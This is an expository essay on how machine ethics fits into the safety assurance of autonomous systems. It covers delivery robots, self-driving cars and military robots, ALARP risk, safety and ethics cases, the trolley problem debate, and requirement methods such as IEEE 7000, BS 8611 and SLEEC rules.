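# Machine ethics in the safety assurance of autonomous systems, civil and military

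## Safety assurance and machine ethics: the background

Safety assurance is the work of justifying the release of a system that could hurt people. Before an aircraft or a railway signal enters service, engineers look for the ways it could cause injury, reduce the risk, test the result and write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Machine ethics, a younger field shared by philosophers and computer scientists, is the study of how to make machines act in ethically acceptable ways, including by having them reason about ethics. Both fields apply to autonomous systems, which choose among courses of action to reach a goal people have set, without needing approval for each action. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and some weapons.

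An autonomous system can meet its safety target and still be ethically objectionable. Suppose the operator of a fleet of pavement delivery robots has promised no more than ten injuries per million encounters with passers-by. The robots injure three people in 990,000 encounters with people on foot, and five in 10,000 encounters with people using wheelchairs or mobility scooters. That is eight injuries in a million encounters, so the fleet meets its target. But the injury rate is one in 330,000 encounters for people on foot and one in 2,000 for people using wheelchairs or scooters, which is 165 times as high. The target covers only the overall rate, which does not show this difference.

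Something close to the example has happened at least once. On 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot collided with Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, who was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that Chaney's video of the collision drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. In ABC7's *Delivery robot hits man on mobility scooter in West Hollywood* (2025), Chaney said the robot kept blocking his way, cut in front of him, stopped so that his scooter ran into it, and then backed into the scooter. In Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), the company said its robot had tried to give way to Chaney and then "came to a full stop". Much of both accounts could be true. A designer would normally count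 stopping as the safe response, but a stopped robot is an obstacle to someone close behind on a scooter. One collision is no evidence of how often such collisions happen, to scooter users or anyone else.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The UK Ministry of Defence writes Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), into contracts with its suppliers, but the standard's definitions work equally well for civil systems such as delivery robots. It defines "safe" as "Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm." Harm is an adverse impact on people: death, physical or psychological injury, or damage to health. A hazard is an item, event, activity or situation that could cause such harm, or damage property or the environment. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Engineers sometimes multiply the two but more often place them on a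 grid. For a delivery robot, one hazard is a sudden stop in front of a following scooter. The harm might be a broken wrist, and the risk depends on how often people are injured and how badly.

A system can be "safe" in this sense and still cause harm. "Unacceptable" implies a judgement about how much harm is too much, and the definition leaves open who makes it. The standard also defines harm narrowly, so a robot that traps a scooter user behind it for a minute, or films everyone it passes, does no harm unless someone is injured. An accident involves *unintended* harm, which excludes the harm a weapon is meant to do. For policy purposes, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) defines safety more loosely as "the state of being protected from danger or harm". That definition lacks the threshold an engineer needs when deciding whether to release a machine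 that moves among people.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have put controls in place. British practice, as set out in the Ministry of Defence's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), is to identify hazards, assess the risks and then reduce the residual risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test deliberately favours safety. A further precaution is reasonable unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is still required. A cheap rear-facing sensor on the delivery robot would easily pass this test, but sending a human attendant with every robot might not.

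Defence Standard 00-056 follows the UK's Health and Safety Executive in matching what the operator has to demonstrate to the size of the risk. If the risk to society is broadly acceptable and no group or individual faces a relatively high risk, following established codes and good practice is enough. If the risk is tolerable only when it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the operator needs good practice plus further measures, until their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The operator must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. In the invented fleet, people facing 165 times the risk of everyone else would presumably count as a group at relatively high risk, so the operator could no longer rely on good practice alone. The clause therefore gives safety engineers some way of noticing who bears a risk, but it only raises the standard of proof and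 does not require the risk to be shared fairly.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the robot, these might be dry pavements at least two metres wide, in daylight. Every safety claim holds only within such a set of conditions. Engineers then check the system in two ways. Verification is checking that the system meets its written requirements, for example that the robot halts within half a metre. Validation is checking that those requirements are the right ones, for example whether the robot should halt within half a metre when a scooter is one metre behind it. The West Hollywood robot may well have passed verification on the behaviour that caused the trouble.

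### The safety case, and an argument in five boxes

Engineers gather all this into a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a broader term that also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. Some researchers want a separate case for ethical acceptability.

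Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body for safety engineers, maintains the rules in the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims appear as "goals", the reasoning that links them as "strategies", and references to evidence as "solutions". Here is a very small case for the delivery robot:

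| Element | Text in the box |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 (rectangle) | The delivery robot is acceptably safe on the pavements of the district |
| Context 1 (rounded box) | Dry pavements at least two metres wide, in daylight, at no more than 6 km/h |
| Strategy 1 (parallelogram) | Argument over each identified hazard |
| Goal 2 (rectangle) | The risk from stopping in front of a following wheelchair or scooter is ALARP |
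| Solution 1 (circle) | Report of braking trials with following wheelchairs and scooters |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from Goal 1 through the strategy to Goal 2 and on to the solution, and mean "is supported by". A line with a hollow arrowhead connects Goal 1 to its context. Together, Goal 1 and its context state that the robot is acceptably safe on the pavements of this district, provided they are dry, wide and in daylight and the robot keeps to 6 km/h. The strategy is to argue this hazard by hazard. Goal 2 covers one hazard, stating that the risk from the robot stopping in front of a wheelchair or scooter behind it is as low as reasonably practicable. The solution is the evidence for this, the report of the braking trials.

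Drawing the argument lets a reader disagree with a particular box or line. A reviewer would quickly object to both goals in this drawing. Braking trials might show that the risk is low, but they can't show that the cost of lowering it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so Goal 2 also needs evidence about costs. Goal 1 is even less well supported, because a real case would need a sub-goal for every hazard and the drawing has only one.

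A missing hazard is harder to spot. If nobody on the team had thought about scooters behind the robot, the diagram would have no Goal 2 and would still look complete. In its examples, the SCSC attaches an assumption to this kind of strategy, "All credible hazards have been identified", and the argument depends heavily on it. The SCSC acknowledges that using the notation does not make an argument true.

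One remedy is to look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguish reasons to believe the claim is false, such as a string of collisions, from reasons to doubt the support for it, such as trials that used only one make of scooter. They write both into the safety case and then try to answer them.

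### Learned components and open streets

All of these methods were developed for systems whose designers could write down what the system was supposed to do. In Bloomfield and colleagues' templates, the case explicitly includes claims that the safety requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Engineers train a camera system to recognise people from examples because they can't write a definition of "person", so they have no written definition to check the system against. Nor can anyone list in advance everything a robot will meet on an open street. Members of the SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* state that current safety practices and standards do not adequately address the specific challenges of autonomous systems.

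Without a complete specification, engineers fall back on statistics, which are discouraging. Rushby's 2018 slides, *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, cite one fairly small dataset of pedestrian accidents in which 26 scenarios covered half of the accidents and another 5,287 were needed to cover the rest. A test team can rehearse the 26, but the others form a long tail of odd events, each of them improbable.

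Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, also shows what engineers lose when they have only test mileage to go on. Let *p* be the probability that a system has no serious faults at all, and *f* the probability that it fails on any one occasion if it does have them. The probability that it gets through *n* occasions without failing is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays constant. If a good assurance case justifies setting *p* at 0.9, the chance of a failure-free life is at least 0.9, however long that life is. If the case doesn't justify any value of *p* above zero, the estimate depends entirely on the second term, which only a record of past operation can support. For cars, Rushby takes a target of five deaths per billion kilometres, close to the German rate, which would mean 200 million kilometres without a failure.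 Without an assurance case, 100,000 failure-free kilometres give modest confidence about the next 100,000, whereas with one, 20,000 are enough for strong confidence. But learned components make the assurance case hard to write, so engineers fall back on what Rushby calls "collecting miles".

Rushby proposes splitting the argument in two. Showing that the machine has an accurate picture of its surroundings probably requires accumulated mileage, while showing that its actions are safe given that picture looks more like ordinary verification. This seems right as far as it goes, though Rushby adds, with a question mark, that the upper levels of decision-making may need ethical judgement.

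Safety assurance may need machine ethics because designers now make decisions that human operators used to make. A human courier who meets a scooter user on a narrow pavement looks, judges and steps aside, and can be blamed for barging through. If the courier is a robot, a designer chose months earlier how much room it would leave and how long it would wait before pushing on. That choice applies to every encounter, none of which the designer sees. It may be a single number in a settings file that nobody on the team thought of as an ethical decision.

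### Machine ethics and Moor's distinction

In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues divide the ethics of robots and AI into two branches. The larger covers how the people who build and run these systems should behave, and the smaller, machine ethics, covers how the machines themselves can behave ethically.

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. At the other extreme are full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. The distinction that matters for engineering is between the two kinds in the middle, implicit and explicit ethical agents. An *implicit* ethical agent has ethical considerations built into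 its design, usually as safety or security features. Moor's examples are the cash machine that checks the balance before paying out and the aircraft device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An *explicit* ethical agent applies general principles to its situation and works out a reasonable resolution when they conflict.

An implicit version of the delivery robot might follow a designer's rule to always keep 1.5 metres clear of any wheelchair. An explicit version would hold principles such as "do not obstruct people who cannot step off the kerb" and "deliver on time", and weigh them against each other when the pavement narrows. Engineers can test the first version on a track. For the second, they must also show that the principles are the right ones, that the robot weighs them sensibly in cases nobody rehearsed, and that it can tell who is able to step off a kerb. Explicit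 ethics therefore adds to an assurance burden that learned components and open streets have already made heavy. Moor saw part of this problem, and thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lack common sense and do poorly in open, unpredictable environments. The objection about common sense has weakened a good deal since 2009, but safety engineers still raise the one about open environments.

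Moor nonetheless wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, and thought that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". Winfield and colleagues argued that all robots and AIs with any real ethical impact should be at least implicit ethical agents. Writing in 2019, they could find only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and all with very limited ethics. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still classes most current applications, including autonomous vehicles, as implicit agents because engineers hard-code their moral behaviour as safety constraints. "Hard-coded" is a poor description of systems that learn much of what they do. Language models blur the line further, because they can produce ethical reasoning on request that may or may not govern what they do next.

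Some critics say machine ethics is just safety under a grander name, and that the laboratory robots are merely "safety plus" machines. Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. The act keeps the child safe, but it is also a moral act because of the intention behind it. They concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that designers do, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This defends the word "ethical", but it attributes the ethics to the designers, and good intentions are poor evidence of how a machine will treat people. In the invented delivery fleet, wheelchair and scooter users suffered five of the eight injuries, though the designers may have wished them no harm.

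## Deciding what is to be assured: the machine's choices, its design or its use

Every assurance case has a top-level claim, and engineers who want to argue that a machine is ethically acceptable must first decide what that claim is about. For the delivery robot, they could claim that the machine's choices are acceptable when it can't avoid obstructing someone and has to choose whom. They could instead make the claim about the design, and defend the clearances and waiting times they picked and the risk those settings impose on each kind of passer-by. Or they could claim that the operator is justified in running these robots on these pavements, and that particular people will answer for the results. A log of the robot's decisions would strongly support a claim about its choices, but it would do very little to show that anyone should be running delivery robots there at all.

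The early literature was mostly about choices, and much of it concerned weapons.

### The robot that behaves better than a soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked whether a robot could obey the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers do. He set out the case that it could in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 2007 technical report on work funded by the US Army. He argued that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself and doesn't act out of fear or revenge. To show that the human record was poor, he cited a 2006 Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. His proposed robot would carry an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any attack that breaks the rules programmed into it.

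In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopted Arkin's goal. They aimed for a machine that commits fewer unlawful acts than people do, leaving aside whether anyone could build a perfectly ethical one. They called this "a low standard to satisfy, though a profoundly important hurdle to clear". Engineers would have to program the robot to comply with the laws of war and with its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, but would not have to solve ethics first. Lin and colleagues suspected that even this would be harder than it sounded. They also hoped that a robot that recorded misconduct and reported it to commanders would deter the soldiers around it.

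There was some reason to hurry, since Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues pointed out that the Defense Department's published roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

The claim that a robot is "better than a soldier" is hard to support, because someone would have to know how often soldiers break the law in a given kind of engagement. The survey Arkin cited can't supply that rate, because it counts people who admit to misconduct and not the engagements in which it happened. Suppose soldiers commit one unlawful act in every 1,000 engagements. A robot no better than the soldiers would have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 engagements without a violation (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so testers would need a clean run of about that length to be 95% confident that the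 robot was better. The test engagements would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to notice any violations. Even then the total could mislead, as it did with the invented delivery fleet, because a robot might commit fewer unlawful acts than soldiers overall while nearly all of its mistakes involved farmers carrying tools.

Many objections to armed robots had little to do with how well the robots would choose. Lin and colleagues listed worries about who would be responsible for an unlawful killing, about enemies capturing or hacking the robots, and about governments going to war more readily with fewer of their own troops at risk. A robot that obeyed the laws of war perfectly could still make wars more frequent. Lin and colleagues also gave a chapter to the acceptability of risk, which a safety engineer would find more familiar than the idea of an ethical robot. It covers consent,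 the population affected, the seriousness and probability of the harm, and who should decide what is acceptable.

### The crash dilemma

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will hit several people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Writers on self-driving cars put the car in the bystander's place. Its brakes have failed and it is going to hit somebody, so its designers have to decide in advance whom it should hit.

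In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put versions of this dilemma online as the Moral Machine. Visitors judged 13 scenes in a session. In each scene the car could keep going or swerve, with different victims each way. The scenes varied in nine ways, including the number of victims, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

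The respondents chose themselves, and many were young men with a university education. Even a better sample would have shown only what people prefer, not how any car behaves or what a car ought to do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not select victims by age, sex or physical condition, rejecting one of the survey's three strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues did not want public opinion to decide the matter, but they thought policymakers should know where it differed from their rules. *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a UK-RAS Network white paper written by five academics for British robotics researchers, interprets the survey as going further and recommending that cars be moral machines that adjust their ethics to the part of the world they are in. The white paper questions whether anyone should treat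 a car as a moral agent.

British officials took up the related question of whether self-driving cars should detect characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, and base decisions on them. The University of York's *Autonomous vehicles and safety* (2020) describes a workshop in November 2019 at which experts from universities, industry and government discussed this. A simple ban would have awkward effects, because British law protects disability as well as age and sex. A car has to recognise a wheelchair to give the person in it more room, but it could also use that ability to choose whom to hit.

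Many engineers think the dilemma has little to do with building cars. Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, told *The Guardian* in 2016 that the team had not yet encountered a real trolley problem, and that the answer would almost always be to brake hard. Physics supports this, since halving a car's speed removes three quarters of its kinetic energy, and tyres already using all their grip for braking have none left for a swerve. The car also cannot detect most of what the Moral Machine survey asked about. It can estimate that the shape ahead is probably a pedestrian and roughly predict where that pedestrian will be a second later, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine knew for certain who would die.

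Philosophers reasonably replied that the ethical question doesn't depend on a crash. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, take an example from Patrick Lin, one of the three who wrote the naval report. A self-driving car with a lorry on one side and a small car on the other can move over within its lane, away from the lorry. This makes the people in the self-driving car safer but puts the people in the small car at more risk. Human drivers do this all the time without thinking, and the self-driving car can observe everything it needs to.

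Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet of cars that keep to the middle of their lanes has four collisions a year with lorries and four with small cars. If the cars instead move away from lorries and closer to small cars, they have one collision a year with lorries and six with small cars. The total falls from eight to seven, but people in small cars suffer 50% more collisions. The manufacturer has made the roads safer overall by putting people in small cars at greater risk without asking them.

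On this reply, the question is still an ethical one, but most of the trolley problem no longer applies. The engineers have to defend a setting that shifts small risks between groups of people over millions of manoeuvres, and they can at least collect data to do so. They no longer need to ask what the car should do when somebody is certain to die.

### Defending the design

Menon and Alexander presented their paper at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York in February 2018. It summarised the position on ethics held by the SCSC's working group on autonomous systems. They argued that the public may reasonably expect a better decision from a developer, who can decide calmly and in advance, than from a driver in an emergency.

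Menon and Alexander are mainly concerned with risk transfer. If a new system moves risk from some people to others, its makers must justify the move explicitly, even if the total risk falls. The move is harder to justify because the people who end up with more risk have usually not agreed to it and may not know the principles the system works on. Civilians in a war may not even know that such systems are in use. For cars, Menon and Alexander suggested that certification should perhaps include an explanation of the vehicle's ethical behaviour.

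The right comparison also depends on what the machine replaces. A self-driving car replaces a human driver, so its makers can compare the two. A diagnostic machine in a remote region may replace nobody, and then the question is whether its errors are worse than no diagnosis. Comparing an autonomous weapon with a soldier omits the weapon's effect on a government's decision to use force. Public reluctance to lose soldiers restrains governments, and machines could weaken that restraint, though Menon and Alexander noted that this might also make governments more willing to intervene for humanitarian reasons.

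To bring this into safety engineering, they used what they call risk profiles, policies for dividing effort among a system's risks while keeping the overall risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under "fairness in improvement", engineers try to cut every risk by a similar absolute amount. Under "fairness in outcome", engineers try to bring every risk to a similar level, so they work on the worst first.

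The two profiles give very different results for the invented delivery fleet. Its robots injure about three people per million encounters on foot and 500 per million with wheelchair and scooter users. Cutting each figure by two per million leaves about one and 498. Both groups are safer by the same amount, but wheelchair and scooter users now face some 480 times the risk of people on foot, up from 165 times. Menon and Alexander thought fairness in improvement would keep a machine's risks in roughly the same proportion to each other as a human operator's. That would follow if engineers cut each risk by the same percentage, but it doesn't follow from equal absolute cuts.

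If the engineers count injuries per encounter, fairness in outcome would direct almost all the effort to wheelchairs and scooters, which seems right. If they count injuries across the whole fleet, they are comparing five with three and may see little to correct. With the profiles, a team has to state its policy, which is better than leaving an unexamined number in a settings file, but someone still has to choose the unit, and that choice can decide the result.

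Two further policies are hard to handle with this method. A company might accept more risk now to save more lives later, for example by putting immature self-driving cars on the road so that good ones arrive sooner. Menon and Alexander would allow this only as an adjustment to another profile, with an explicit justification in the safety case, because the company may not be able to show that the risk is ALARP in the short term. A company might also accept a safety risk in return for better security. It can't use the ALARP test to justify this, because the test excludes benefits outside safety.

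Menon and Alexander proposed writing these decisions up in an "ethics case" that would sit beside the safety case and refer to it. Its top claim is that the behaviour of the autonomous system is ethically appropriate for its proposed context of use. Five claims support it:

- The developers defined a code of professional ethics and kept to it.
- They specified the machine's own ethics adequately, in line with the law and norms of the place where it will work.
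- The intent of those ethics survived translation into design requirements and decisions about risk.
- The machine behaves as those ethics require.
- The developers found any conflicts between its behaviour and its ethics, and mitigated them so far as is reasonably practicable.

The evidence would include audit records, public consultations, test results and an analysis of the gaps between what the machine does and what it should do. A safety engineer could start collecting most of this now. But the top claim is still about behaviour, and none of the five covers whether anyone should deploy the machine or who will be accountable for it afterwards. Menon and Alexander also left out systems that keep learning in use, which they assumed would not be feasible in the short term.

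A decade earlier, the philosopher Robert Sparrow had drawn a similar boundary for weapons. In *Building a Better WarBot*, Sparrow (2008) observed that unmanned systems help to determine who lives and dies in war, so their designers must consider ethical requirements as well as operational ones. He divided the issues into building safe systems and designing for the law of armed conflict, and kept to the questions that designers face in their work. He acknowledged that larger questions might give reason to doubt that building robots for some military purposes is wise, but thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that robotic weapons had no ethical use if there must be militaries at all.

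This division of labour is sensible and gives designers something they can act on. But a team could meet every requirement under both headings and still deliver a weapon that nobody should field. Someone other than the designer has to be accountable for the decision to field it.

### Justifying the use

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show that asking about a machine's choices may reveal little. Both involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when its readings indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. According to the UK-RAS Network paper, Boeing's engineers probably did not think of MCAS as autonomous, but in effect it was, because it acted on its own assessment without involving the pilots. On the first flight, the pilots overrode it repeatedly, but the aircraft still crashed. The useful questions were whether pilots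 could realistically take back control and whether the American regulator had relied too much on Boeing when it certified the aircraft, rather than whether MCAS had chosen ethically.

Those questions are about organisations, whereas the UK-RAS Network paper observed that many documents on the ethics of robots and AI were either very general or about the responsibilities of individuals. The paper left open whether a machine could be a moral agent, but asked whether it was appropriate to call it one if that absolved its developers and operators of responsibility. They would find it convenient to blame an explicit ethical agent, Moor's term for a machine that applies ethical principles for itself. This worry probably explains much of the later emphasis on accountable people.

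They also asked who should decide about a system's design and use. The obvious answer is the people who stand to benefit and the people who bear the risk. With a delivery fleet these are mostly different people, since the customer is at home and the scooter user is on the pavement. Where the public is affected, the state usually decides for it, as when it approves a driverless railway. That works less well for a machine that keeps learning after approval. They asked whether, if cars learn from one another, an owner should be able to refuse what the other cars have learned.

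Naming an accountable person is of little use if that person can't do what the role demands. The UK-RAS Network paper applies the principle that "ought implies can" to ships' captains who move ashore to supervise vessels remotely. To save money, operators will probably have each captain watch several ships. If a captain can't keep track of all of them, the operator has to change the design or the workload, because it can't fairly hold the captain responsible for what happens.

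Engineers can partly test whether a driver will intervene when needed. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, working with Volvo, had drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After half an hour, the vehicle in front pulled aside to reveal an obstacle. Of 76 drivers who had received reminders or explicit instructions about their duty to supervise, 21 crashed while looking at the obstacle. A manufacturer whose safety case relied on the driver to intervene would still have had a crash more than a quarter of the time, even with a named, trained and attentive person in the seat.

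A claim about justified use requires evidence of this kind, about people and organisations as well as machines. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) built an argument that a particular system is ethically acceptable when operating in a well-defined context. Defence policy has moved in the same direction, and the British Ministry of Defence issued a directive in 2024 titled *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*.

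The danger is that an organisation can produce a chain of signatures much more easily than it can build a robot that behaves well around wheelchairs. A case for justified use therefore has to include the evidence about design and behaviour that the earlier approaches required, as well as address purpose, consent and responsibility.

### Where the older answers survive

The dates of this work only loosely fit a steady advance from the machine's choices to human responsibility. Lin and colleagues were already writing about consent to risk in 2008, the year Sparrow's paper on design appeared online, and the Moral Machine results came out several months after Menon and Alexander had urged engineers to look beyond the trolley problem.

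The SCSC working group was summarising its position on ethics in 2018, but its later guidance does not explicitly consider ethics. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019), which Menon also co-wrote, set out the group's first objectives. It covered only the software and hardware that turn an input into an output, and left organisational matters to existing safety management. By the third version (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022), the group had added objectives for whole vehicles and for the people around them. It also compared its objectives with the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI. Against the checklist's question about an ethics review board, the group wrote that "Explicit consideration of ethics is intentionally outside the scope of this document."

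The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the guidance covers some ethical matters under other names. The working group matched the checklist's questions about disabled users to its objectives on interfaces and on the demands a system makes of people, and the questions about unfair bias to its objectives on training data and measured performance. In a sample scheme for adjusting the work to the level of risk, it listed a check for bias at the highest level of criticality but not at the basic one. It had no objective directly associated with the checklist's question about the definition of fairness. A team building delivery robots could therefore follow the guidance and measure the 165-fold difference in risk, but still have no agreed definition of fairness to judge it by.

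Leaving ethics out is defensible, because safety engineers have no special authority to say what is fair, and guidance that tried to settle the matter might never be finished. The working group also wanted to concentrate on problems peculiar to autonomy and avoid repeating general advice. The SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), the latest version, has the same stated aims. However, Wagner and Carlan (2024) stated in the SCSC's journal that the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must also discuss ethical considerations.

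Outside safety engineering, work on machines that make moral choices is thriving. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement Through the Delphi Experiment*, trained a language model on 1.7 million human moral judgements so that it could judge new situations. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested about fifty language models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas and compared their answers with people's. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the character and values it wants them to have. Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating good judgement to laying down rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. This is an attempt to build something close to Moor's explicit ethical agent in a very widely used product.

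The engineers' objections to the crash dilemma carry less weight for language models. People ask these models for advice on moral problems every day, so the cases are not rare. Users also generally describe the relevant facts in words, so the model doesn't have to infer them from a camera image. Developers can collect and study thousands of answers, and if the model only gives advice, those answers are direct evidence about what they want to assure.

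A language model's answers to ethical questions are much weaker evidence once the model controls a machine. If engineers used a language model to plan a delivery robot's route, they would have to show that the model's stated principles governed the robot's movements and that the robot recognised wheelchairs. Sensible answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas would be almost no evidence of how much room the robot leaves for a scooter.

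## Writing ethical requirements that engineers can check

An ethical requirement states what a system must or must not do for ethical reasons, in words that let a tester check whether it complies. For example, a tester can check whether a delivery robot leaves enough room for a scooter only if someone has written down how much room is enough. "Respect people's autonomy" is too vague to be a requirement, because two testers could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it had done so. Most guidance on AI ethics is equally general. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, cite research which found that 75% of ethics frameworks contain only general principles and more than 80% give little or no practical information.

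Engineers have at least three procedures for writing ethical requirements they can check. IEEE 7000 starts from what people value, BS 8611 from what could go wrong, and the SLEEC method from what the machine can do.

### Starting from values: IEEE 7000

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7000 in 2021 as a model process for addressing ethical concerns during design. The process starts from a concept of operations, which describes what the system will do, where, and around whom. The team uses this description to identify stakeholders, including people who will never buy or operate the system. It then questions them from several ethical standpoints, asking what good and harm would follow if such systems were everywhere, how the systems would affect people's character, and what duties they might lead someone to neglect. The team sorts the answers under a small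 number of core values, which the organisation then ranks.

The team derives ethical value requirements from each value, some for the machine and some for the organisation, and then derives ordinary system requirements from them. Engineers treat anything that could prevent a requirement from being met as a risk and choose controls for it. The process produces the requirements and a value register that traces each requirement to its value.

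In the example of the invented delivery fleet, suppose wheelchair users say they value getting about without asking for help. An ethical value requirement might be that a wheelchair user can always get past a robot without leaving the pavement or asking anyone to move it. A system requirement might then be that the robot stays at least 1.5 metres from any wheelchair.

A tester can check with a tape measure whether a robot keeps 1.5 metres away from a wheelchair, but this is a bad requirement. A robot 50 centimetres wide and a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide would need 2.7 metres of pavement to pass each other, and the fleet's operational design domain includes pavements two metres wide. A robot that stopped short to keep its distance would block the way. A better requirement would be for the robot to pull in to one side and, where there is no room to pass, back up to a wider stretch within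 a set time. The value register helps here because it records that the clearance was only a means of letting people through.

IEEE 7000 lets each organisation choose its own values and thresholds, so two companies could both follow the standard and set clearances that differ by a metre.

### Starting from hazards: BS 8611

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design and use of robots, will look more familiar to safety engineers because it applies hazard analysis to ethics. The British Standards Institution published the first edition in 2016 and the current one in 2023. BS 8611 defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, which includes damage to psychological, social and environmental well-being. This definition of harm is much wider than the one in Defence Standard 00-056.

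The team starts with a description of the robot and how people will use it. They identify ethical hazards, estimate the risk from each, choose measures to reduce that risk and decide how to verify that the measures work. The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards as a starting point, including deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot. A ready-made list makes a team less likely to overlook a hazard, but it can also discourage them from looking for hazards that aren't on it.

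The output is a list of hazards, each with its measures and a means of verification. For the delivery robot, one hazard is blocking a narrow pavement. The ethical harm might be that a wheelchair user feels humiliated and stops using the street. The measure could be the same backing-up behaviour as before, but it would be verified differently, by having wheelchair users try the street with robots on it and say whether they would use it again.

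Zhou and Chen do something similar with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that starts from losses the stakeholders will not accept and works back to the control actions that could lead to them. They include loss of fairness among those losses and apply the method to software that shortlists job applicants. All such work is weakest in estimating risk, because engineers have records of broken wrists but hardly any of humiliation. They still have to decide how much humiliation is unacceptable.

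### Starting from capabilities: SLEEC rules

A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule takes the form "when a trigger occurs, then respond within a time limit, unless an exception holds". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process. The first three stages produce and check the rules, and the last two build them into the machine and verify the result.

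One example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. In the first stage, the team lists what the robot can sense and do, such as recognising that somebody is on the floor and calling emergency support. In the second, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers and users picks the relevant principles and finds a proxy for each, something within the robot's capabilities that can stand in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy is assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition. The group then uses the proxies to question the purpose of each capability, and writes rules. One rule is that when the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call within that time.

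A tester can now check "respect autonomy" with an actor, a gym mat and a stopwatch. In the third stage, software compares the rules with each other and with the robot's goals. For ALMI, this reveals that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues therefore apply the ban on calling without assent only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new capability to check for responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting any answer.

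The word "unless" also causes problems. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Earlier researchers translated "unless" into logic as "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. By a common convention, the last exception that holds takes priority, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. If the rule listed the exceptions in the other order, the curtains would stay closed.

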